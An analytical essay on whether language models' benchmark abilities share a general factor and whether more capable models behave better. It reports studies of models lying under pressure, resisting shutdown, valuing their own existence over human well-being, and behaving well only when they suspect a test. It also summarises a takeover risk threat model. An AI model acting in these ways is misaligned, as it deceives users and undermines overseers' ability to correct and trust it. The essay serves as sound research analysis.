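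A single number still misses some information about a model's abilities. Four of the benchmarks in Zhu's analysis imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, and they formed no factor of their own. But when Zhu used 11 benchmarks to predict results on one of these four, three factors did slightly better than one, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The advantage reversed with another family of prediction methods, so the extra information seems to be small.

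Correlations can be much lower among small models. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Two mathematics tests ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but one test of common sense had rank correlations of only 0.20 and 0.06 with two others. Three tests of summarising also ranked the models differently, but two were in Chinese and one in English, so they may have measured command of the language as much as skill at summarising. One would expect lower correlations in a sample that leaves out large models, because large models tend to be better than small ones at most things.

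Epoch AI checked more directly whether abilities correlate better within a domain than across domains. It sorted about 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and ranked the models on each benchmark. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank in coding is therefore a good guide to its rank in mathematics, though another mathematics test would be a slightly better one.

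### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins different tests

Epoch AI cites this agreement between benchmarks as the reason for having a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI says the index now combines 41 benchmarks, but hardly any model has been tested on most of them. Older models were not tested on the newer benchmarks, and evaluators don't run the newest models on benchmarks that are far too easy for them. Epoch AI therefore connects the benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one.

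Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy test and 27% on a medium one, while a new model gets 73% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, the old model is one unit below the medium test and the new one is one unit above it, so the new model is two units more capable. A model gets 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, so the hard test must also be two units harder than the easy one, although neither model took both. With real data, Epoch AI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once.

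Epoch AI gives a general score only to models with results on at least four benchmarks. It also gives separate scores for domains such as mathematics and software engineering. In one of its examples, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI estimates that the highest general score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point difference represents roughly four months of progress.

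The index predicts scores on individual benchmarks well, which is evidence for a single dimension. The existence of the index is not evidence, because the index assumes a single dimension. Individual benchmarks have a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the index, but this overstates the agreement because each benchmark helps determine the index.

### "Claudiness", and two explanations of the common dimension

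Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, is about the variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. The first principal component of the data behind the index accounted for about half of the variance. That is less than in most other analyses, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores.

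The second component was only about as large as chance might produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The post's author first described it as being good at tasks with many steps but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague who saw the results said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

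Some of this pattern was inevitable. Principal components are at right angles to one another, so if the first has only positive weights, every later one must have both positive and negative weights. But the models did not have to group by company.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the large common dimension. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities and improving each takes unrelated work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things. Abilities would then be correlated across models even though developers could build each one largely independently of the others, like planning and goals in the robot factory.

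Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds, just as either a common cause or many overlapping processes can explain the general factor in people. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and multi-step tasks and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude has since become very strong at mathematics, but this could have happened in either world, through targeted work on mathematics or through general improvement.

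Developers' spending may be better evidence. They pay for specialised training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if improving one ability raised all the others equally. Epoch AI points out, though, that they might do this even if the training also helped with other tasks. If abilities rise together only because developers train each one, models would keep improving across the board only for as long as developers could afford to do so.

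Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that was not in their training data and checking whether those with high general scores do better. Outsiders seldom know what the training data contained, so they can't easily tell which tests are unusual.

### How a shared trend produces a correlation

The abilities of language models released at different times correlate partly because later models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies in a sample that includes both 5-year-olds and 15-year-olds, because both increase with age.

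Suppose half of the models come from 2023 and half from 2025. Among models from the same year, two skills are completely unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The 2025 models average 6 points higher on both skills. Each year's average is then 3 points away from the overall average, which adds 3² = 9 to the variance of each skill. The two skills have only this 9 in common, so they correlate at

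9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

The first principal component of twelve such skills would explain 91% of the variance, more than in any analysis in the table. But among models from a single year, performance on one skill would be uncorrelated with performance on the others.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. METR's time-horizon estimates, for example, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

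Researchers can remove the trend by predicting each model's scores from its release date, then analysing only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points and reported that the prediction failed.

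The trend therefore explains some of the correlation, but far from all of it. Adjusting for the trend may remove too much. If newer models really have more of some general ability, subtracting the effect of the date also subtracts part of that ability, as Zhu acknowledges. The adjustment also does not correct for differences in size and cost, which can be large even between models released on the same day.

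### Separating size from ability

The number of parameters in a model correlated at 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Kearns then asked how much of the general factor remained after controlling for model size, using results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

Some of these tasks were much more closely related than others. The rank correlation was 0.93 between answering questions about a table of penguins and answering questions about coloured objects, but only 0.11 between judging whether statements about sport are plausible and working out who is lying in a logic puzzle. The average correlation was 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average fell to 0.48, close to the figure for people.

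Kearns then built a model he calls the structured capabilities model. It adds an earlier step to ordinary factor analysis, in which a language model's size influences its abilities, which then influence its scores. Size sets only the expected level of ability, so two language models of the same size can still differ. Kearns also replaced the usual straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts from the score a language model would get by guessing, such as 50% when there are two options.

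In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the structured version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that size produced the illusion of a single general factor.

I think this goes beyond Kearns's results. When he used the S-shaped curve but left out size, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when he included it. So the general factor broke up mainly because of the curve, and taking account of size made little difference. Size still accounted for between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three new factors. And because he allowed the factors to correlate, there might be a general factor above them, like the "size" factor of Thurstone's boxes.

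Kearns also used each method to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The structured model did better than the main alternative on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its average advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The fall in the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is a simpler and safer finding, and it suggests that size explains only part of the relation between abilities.

### Whether the common dimension is shrinking

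Krakauer argues that the general factor in language models rose and has since declined. He applied principal component analysis to four benchmarks in four successive periods. The benchmarks were MMLU, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the programming test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
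| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 all the companies used the same method, training ever larger networks on more data, and then began to try different ones, such as training some models to reason at length before answering. This would fit the contingent view, since the correlation would depend on developers' choices.

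The fall to 64% comes from only four models. In Krakauer's simulations with seven models, four unrelated tests would give a first component of 64% or more about one time in 20, and with four models this would happen more often. The 64% figure is therefore compatible with either a strong general factor or none, and Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor in that period.

He is more confident about the earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, but this also depends on very few models. For a single pair of tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.90 among eight models, and from −0.05 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.73 among seven. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, so the tests may also have become too easy, which lowers correlations among models as it does among people.

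Krakauer also sees signs of trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the first component was close to a plain average of the five scores, and removing such an average forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25. Removing *g* from students' test scores has a similar effect. Any evidence of real trade-offs would have to come from which pairs are negative, not from the average.

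The paper's counts are also inconsistent. One passage gives 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, which form only 15 pairs, while another gives 28 for eight benchmarks, which is the right number. The paper's most striking result is a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of general knowledge. This would mean that programming and knowledge are almost unrelated, but the number appears only in a caption. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that set, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.7.

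Zhu's data are from July 2026, long after companies began to train models to reason at length, and the first component still accounts for 79% of the variance. That makes a collapse in the correlations unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest decline, because Zhu used different tests and a wider range of models.

### Putting people on the same scale

These correlations all come from comparing models with each other, and the pattern changes when people are included. Most adults do very well on certain abstract visual puzzles but no better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. No single scale can represent both results, because it would have to put people above the models for one test and below them for the other.

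In 2026, researchers extended the method behind the ECI to four axes and added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. They named the axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks in which a model has to act as well as answer), and older question-answering tests. How much a model's strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another depends on the benchmark.

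At the end of August 2026, the leading models outperformed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one set of PhD-level questions, skilled people from outside the field got 22%, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model got 95%. The models were at about the level of a skilled generalist in agentic tasks, and probably above the average adult but below experts in fluid intelligence.

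The positions of the human groups are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed, among other things, that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each new version of a model is probably better than the last. Four of the ten runs still put the human groups in somewhat different places. But the four axes predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did, so the extra axes captured real patterns in the scores.

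Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave ten models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to look for a hidden token and loses marks for reopening a box that is known to be empty. When the game showed pictures of eight boxes, people averaged 0.96 out of 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 0.41 over three attempts with the same setup, and its scores varied widely, although it had a record of its earlier moves and the people had to remember theirs. When the game used text instead of pictures, the best models matched or outscored people.

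A strong general factor among models does not rule out such weaknesses. If every model reads pictures poorly, the best model overall can still be the best at reading them, and the correlations can remain just as high.

### Uneven results in the newest models

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports success rates for research tasks that OpenAI staff gave to AI agents. In October 2026, the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models.

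Like the trouble with pictures, this unevenness is compatible with a strong general factor. On the S-shaped curve used for the ECI, one agent could succeed at 25% of one kind of task and 79% of another if the two kinds differed in difficulty by 2.4 units. The improvement from 23% to 46% is worth about 1 unit on that curve, so the gap between the two kinds of task would be more than twice as large as seven months of progress.

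Models that ranked differently from one task to another would contradict a general factor. This may have happened on TASTE, a test of research judgement by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026). The model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and chooses the one in each pair that it thinks experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored lower (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). That month, Epoch AI reported that the same model's ECI score was roughly level with the highest on record.

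TASTE is close to the kind of unusual test that Epoch AI wanted for distinguishing the deep world from the contingent one. If a single ability governed performance on every test, GPT-6.2 Astra should have done better than the models tested in August. But 92 pairs are too few to rank models reliably, since a model that guessed every time would score below 50% nearly half the time. The result is better evidence of a gap between the model and people, because a judge whose true rate of agreement with the experts was 77% would almost never score below 50% on 92 pairs.

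## Whether more capable language models behave better, 2024 to 2026

A language model can rank near the top in mathematics and programming and still lie to its users. Since 2024, researchers have tested many models on both ability and conduct to see whether the two go together. These comparisons test for independence in a population, so they can show whether today's stronger models tend to behave better, but not whether someone could build a strong model that behaves badly.

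### Safety tests that measure ability

AI companies often report that a new model has better safety scores as well as better scores in mathematics and programming. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. They analysed the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance, as a capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

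Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Two of the benchmarks were meant to measure alignment, meaning how well a model's answers match people's preferences. Capability correlated at 0.79 with scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades the answers to 80 conversational questions, and at 0.62 with scores on Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Neither result is surprising, because people prefer answers that are correct and well written.

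Ren and colleagues compared these figures with the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, 0.675, and concluded that the alignment tests were very similar to capability tests. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a test usually correlates more strongly with a summary of many tests than with any single one. If twelve benchmarks all correlated with each other at 0.675, the first principal component would explain 70% of the variance, and each benchmark would correlate with it at √0.70, or 0.84. By that standard, MT-Bench is almost a capability test, while Chatbot Arena is noticeably less of one.

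Ren and colleagues worried about "safetywashing", in which companies could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. But a high correlation between safety scores and capability doesn't prove that the safety test measures the wrong thing. If more capable models did behave better, even a perfect test of conduct would correlate with capability. To find out whether they do, researchers need tests that a model can't pass just by knowing more.

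### Knowing the truth and telling it

TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model that repeats one may be mistaken rather than dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates error from dishonesty by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it appears to believe.

One of their 1,500 examples concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first give the model a task that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for someone whom the truth would embarrass. They then ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. If it states something false that it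 believes, it is inaccurate but not dishonest.

Ten leading models listed in the paper all lied often, from 27% of examples for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the honesty correlation is wide, from about −0.8 to −0.3.

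Part of the negative correlation may come from how Ren and colleagues defined the honesty score, which is 100% minus the percentage of lies. Dodging a question therefore scores the same as telling the truth, and so does having no consistent belief to contradict. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, which can lower their scores even if they are no more inclined to lie. For example, suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50% of examples and a large one in 90%, and each lies in half of those. They lie in 25% and 45% of all examples, so the large model's honesty score is 20 points lower.

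A blogger later compared MASK's public leaderboard with three capability benchmarks and got the opposite result. Honesty correlated at 0.52 with scores on ARC-AGI-1, which consists of abstract puzzles, and at 0.47 with scores on LiveBench, which mixes different kinds of tasks. The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was only 0.15, and its confidence interval included zero. Each comparison covered 24 to 28 models. All three correlations were higher without Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for such a capable model.

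These results need not conflict. Computing power reflects the scale of training, but a developer can also raise a model's test scores considerably by improving the later stages of training, which may also be when it teaches the model to be honest. The leaderboard also included newer models, such as a version of Claude 4 Sonnet that reasons before answering, which avoided lying in 95% of examples. If companies began to train more heavily for honesty in 2025, and those with the strongest models did so most, the correlation could change from negative to positive even if the effect of ability on honesty stayed the same.

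Honesty can also change while ability stays the same. Ren and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, to be honest and truthful, and its honesty score rose by 12 points.

### The Pythia models

The relation between ability and truthfulness may also change direction as models grow. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, studied 63 models that had not yet been trained to be chatbots. One series, Pythia, has eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Those that scored higher on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, tended to score lower on TruthfulQA (a correlation of −0.989). Among large models from several other series, the correlation was positive, above 0.78.

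Amin's title is misleading, because TruthfulQA doesn't measure lying. More likely, small models get better at imitating human writing as they grow, and so repeat more of the misconceptions in it, while larger models have learned enough to avoid some of these mistakes. Earlier researchers had observed the same fall and rise in TruthfulQA scores.

The eight models are the same design in different sizes, so they are not independent cases. If one score rises steadily with size and another falls, their correlation will be near −1 even if the two are otherwise unrelated. A correlation of −0.989 would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with eight models, but this one is closer to a single observation of how one series changed with size than to eight observations.

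Amin estimates that the correlation changes direction at about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The upper end is beyond the largest Pythia model, so the series alone is weak evidence of the change. The evidence comes mainly from other series, some of which have only three or four models. Amin also reports a correlation of 0.72 between a programming test and a science test across 34 of the most advanced models, but this has no bearing on truthfulness.

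In the Qwen3 and Phi series, whose developers selected the training text more carefully, Amin found no size at which better reasoning went with lower truthfulness. Other parts of the training also differed between series, so text selection may not be the cause. But if the pattern holds up, a trade-off between reasoning and truthfulness scores isn't a general feature of small language models.

### A general factor of good conduct

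Honesty is only one part of good conduct, since an honest model might still be easy to talk into helping a criminal. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine companies on 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, avoiding manipulation, resisting attacks, accepting human control, and not scheming against developers or users. It used 904 scenarios, many of them conversations with several turns, in which behaving well has a drawback. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims to have startup experience, and the model has to stand by its criticism of the plan.

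Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each response from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its grades correlated at 0.84 with the average grades of five human raters. Claude and the raters agreed much less about the reasons for the grades, especially about which bad behaviours a model had shown. Anthropic's models took three of the top four places, although Petrova and Burden found negligible bias when Claude graded other versions of Claude.

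Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60% of the variance, and the second for only 8%. Petrova and Burden call the first a general alignment factor and compare it to *g*. The 60% share is at the top of the usual range for human mental abilities, but a little below most of the figures for language models' abilities.

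The details of this pattern are uncertain because there were fewer models than behaviours. The first component itself is much less uncertain, because its eigenvalue was 22.3 and random data with the same number of models and behaviours would rarely produce one above 5.3.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative relation to the general factor, at −0.11. Petrova and Burden describe this as a possible tension within alignment, because an agent needs to persist with its goals to be useful but must also accept being shut down. They also write that models with a high general score showed less self-preserving behaviour, which is inconsistent with their grading scale. A grade of 5 is supposed to mean exemplary conduct, so a negative relation should mean that the generally better-behaved models were slightly worse at accepting shutdown or replacement. The inconsistency hardly matters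 for a relation this weak. With 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so self-preservation may be unrelated to the other behaviours.

### Capability and the companies behind it

Petrova and Burden then checked whether the general alignment factor only measured capability. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks, the factor and the index had a correlation of 0.72. Squaring this gives 52%, so only about half of the variation in the factor is associated with capability.

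That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.88. Capability could share as little as 16% of its variance with conduct, or as much as 78%. Statisticians calculate such an interval by converting the correlation to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly the same for every value. On that scale 0.72 becomes 0.908, and the standard error is 1 / √(19 − 3), or 0.25. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.418 and 1.398, which convert back to correlations of 0.39 and 0.88.

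The correlation is clearly positive, but this doesn't necessarily mean that capability improves conduct. Some companies spend more than others on both capability and conduct, and spending alone could produce the whole correlation, as schooling could for intelligence and liberal views. To do so, spending would have to correlate at about 0.85 with each.

The scores do differ a great deal by company. This table covers the six companies with at least three models in the study.

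| Company | Models | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 4.33 | 4.66 | 4.55 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 3.69 | 4.53 | 4.08 |
| Google | 4 | 3.59 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 3.31 | 3.77 | 3.46 |
| Meta | 3 | 3.32 | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| Mistral | 3 | 2.92 | 3.16 | 3.04 |

Anthropic's lowest-scoring model scores higher than every model from the other companies except OpenAI. Across all 24 models, which company made a model accounts for about 85% of the variation in overall scores. Randomly sorting the models into nine groups of the same sizes as the companies' sets of models would account for 35% on average.

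Comparing models from the same company removes some of this confusion, because they are likely to have had similar safety training. Alibaba's four Qwen3 models behaved better the larger they were, but the largest, with 235 billion parameters, scored only 0.46 points higher than the smallest, with 14 billion. In both generations of Google models that Petrova and Burden tested, the larger Pro model did better than the cheaper Flash model. Mistral Large scored the lowest of the three Mistral models. So capability and conduct may be modestly related within companies, but the differences between companies are mostly larger.

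The general alignment factor has the same two possible explanations as the general factor in models' abilities. Good behaviours could depend on something shared inside each model, so that training one would improve the others. There is some evidence for this in emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more broadly. Another possibility is that careful companies train for each good behaviour separately. Petrova and Burden accept that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

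### Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

A model's preferences, if it has stable ones, might improve or worsen its conduct. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for such preferences in *Utility Engineering* by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

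They then fitted a statistical model that goes back to the psychologist Thurstone and gives each outcome an average value and a variance. The bigger the gap between two outcomes' averages, the more often the language model should choose the one with the higher average. If two outcomes have average values of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the gap is one standard deviation of the difference between them, and the language model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

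More capable models had more consistent preferences, but not necessarily better values. They were more decisive and less often had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they get larger. They found some of these values alarming, since some models valued their own existence above human well-being.

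Such preferences may be related to behaviour. Using the same method, Ren and colleagues found that models that valued honest actions more highly lied less often on MASK. The correlation was about −0.5 in the weaker of two versions of the calculation.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that the choices were so coherent. Researchers can often find values that fit choices a model has already made. A harder test is whether those values still fit when the options change slightly. For example, a model that prefers a new park for a town over a new museum should still prefer the park if it becomes safer and better kept.

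They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, only 60% of the sets of seven versions passed this test. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time, so the failures were not due to misunderstanding which versions were better.

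The clearest evidence about size comes from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table gives the share of sequences that passed.

| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.4 more coherent at every size, but the middle version was more coherent than the largest. Ministral, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 58% without reasoning, about the same as the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge with scale. They suggest that developers may make small models more coherent by training them on larger models' answers.

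The new test did not confirm the earlier claim, but it was not an exact repetition of the earlier study, and it has weaknesses. A sequence fails if a model's win rate drops even slightly at one step. Yet a model that always chooses the park passes, even though it ignores how good or bad the park is. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score (80%), also had the flattest responses on average. A more lenient measure, of how closely each sequence followed any rising pattern, averaged 0.93 out of 1.

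Both studies could be partly right, because the largest models may seldom contradict themselves about a fixed list of outcomes and still make erratic choices when the wording changes. In the new study, models using reasoning passed 89% of the sequences about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom, so a model may have fairly stable preferences about some things and hardly any about others. Häggström's account of why a superintelligence would keep its final goal assumes a mind with one fixed goal, and current language models don't look much like that.

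### Systematic and random errors

A model with a stable wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in this way or more like a disorganised person whose mistakes serve no purpose. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

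Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both models have an average squared error of 4. Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" for the share of this error that is random (variance) rather than systematic (bias), which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

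One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 series on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. The effect of model size was less consistent. In the Qwen3 series, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

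Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. A student who doesn't know an answer may guess A today and C tomorrow but still want to pass the exam. High variance in a model's answers to a science question could likewise mean that the model is unsure, not that it lacks a goal. Systematic error is just as ambiguous, because a model that always gives the same wrong date may have learned the wrong date.

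The random share of a model's error can also rise while both bias and variance fall. If a larger model cuts its squared bias from 4 to 1 and its variance from 1 to 0.5, the random share rises from 20% to 33%. In one of the experiments, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so the random share of their error rose even as their results improved.

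It is also unclear whether long reasoning makes errors more random. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. One difficulty is that models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing short and long attempts at the same question, and the long attempts were still more inconsistent. But a model may reason longer on a particular attempt because it is unsure. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share of their errors fell slightly for all but one model, which suggests that long reasoning is more a sign that a model is struggling than a cause of random errors.

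The experiments are still some evidence against the view that today's models single-mindedly pursue one goal. They are weaker evidence about hidden goals, as the paper acknowledges, because researchers can measure bias and variance only where the right answer is known. A model with a hidden goal might still answer science questions as well as it could.

### From good conduct to terminal goals

A model with good terminal goals will usually behave well in a test. A model with other goals may also behave well if it can work out that bad behaviour would lead its developers to retrain or replace it, just as a shopkeeper may give correct change only to keep customers. Good conduct is therefore weaker evidence of good goals in a model that can plan like this.

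Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that a model with good goals passes a safety test 95% of the time. If a model with bad goals is too weak to hide them, it might pass only 30% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of good goals from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. If the model is capable enough to pass 90% of the time despite bad goals, a pass raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. The developer therefore learns almost nothing from the more capable model's score, even though it may well be higher.

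To behave well only in tests, a model has to suspect that it is being tested. Developers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out, but such checks may be getting harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitoring matters because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

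A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes comparisons of conduct harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave differently elsewhere. Human raters gave Petrova and Burden's scenarios an average of 3.9 out of 5 for plausibility, and a stronger model might be better at noticing what is artificial about them. Some of the correlation between capability and conduct could then come from recognising tests.

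Bad conduct is somewhat more informative, because a model trying to look good would avoid it. But many failures have nothing to do with goals. A model may reveal private information because a user tricked it, or help with a harmful project because it didn't understand the project's purpose. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, so their conduct could improve even if their terminal goals stayed the same or got worse.

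### The chance of misalignment and the harm it could do

Even if more capable models were less likely to have bad goals, they could still be more dangerous. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of working against its developers, compared with 2% for the old one, but could do ten times as much damage if it did. The expected damage would be five times as high.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates three ways capability could raise the risk. A more capable model might be more likely to deceive its developers and work against them without their noticing. People might use it more widely and check its work less, which would give it more chances to cause harm. It might also be better at causing harm, for example by quietly weakening a company's computer security.

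Tests of conduct measure only how likely misalignment is, and do so imperfectly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects misalignment to become more likely as models become more capable, mainly because stronger models can do more reasoning that nobody can read. The positive correlation found by Petrova and Burden doesn't contradict this, because deception that developers fail to notice would not lower a model's score.

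The post also gives rough guesses about the total risk if a company made no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. For AI systems that tripled the pace of AI research, the estimated risk is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over the world. The estimate rises to 5% for systems that made research ten times as fast, and to 25% for systems just capable enough to do all of it without people. The post stresses that these numbers are very uncertain. They rise so steeply because the three sources of risk grow together.

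Redwood Research expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before models have the ability and access to do most of the damage. It is less confident of this if models keep reasoning in text that people can read, because dangerous goals might then become plausible only once models are already very powerful.

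## Changing one model's goals while its abilities stay, 2025 to 2026

Petrova and Burden's 24 models differed in maker, size, age and training, so their scores can't show why some behaved better than others. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by copying a single model, training the copies differently and comparing them. The copies start out identical, so any reliable difference must come from the training. In the robot factory, this would mean flicking the switch on one robot and checking whether its planning got worse.

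### The ideal experiment

Suppose researchers make three copies of a model. They leave one alone, train another on examples of bad conduct, and train a control copy on the same number of ordinary examples, because any extra training can disturb a model. Then they test all three, with these made-up results:

| Copy | Ability | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 70 | 80 |
| Trained on bad conduct | 68 | 40 |
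| Control | 68 | 79 |

The bad examples lowered conduct by 39 points compared with the control. Ability fell by 2 points with both the bad and the ordinary examples, so the bad examples had no additional effect on it.

Researchers can also train a model for ability and check whether its conduct changes. Developers can set ability and conduct fully independently only if training for either one leaves the other unchanged.

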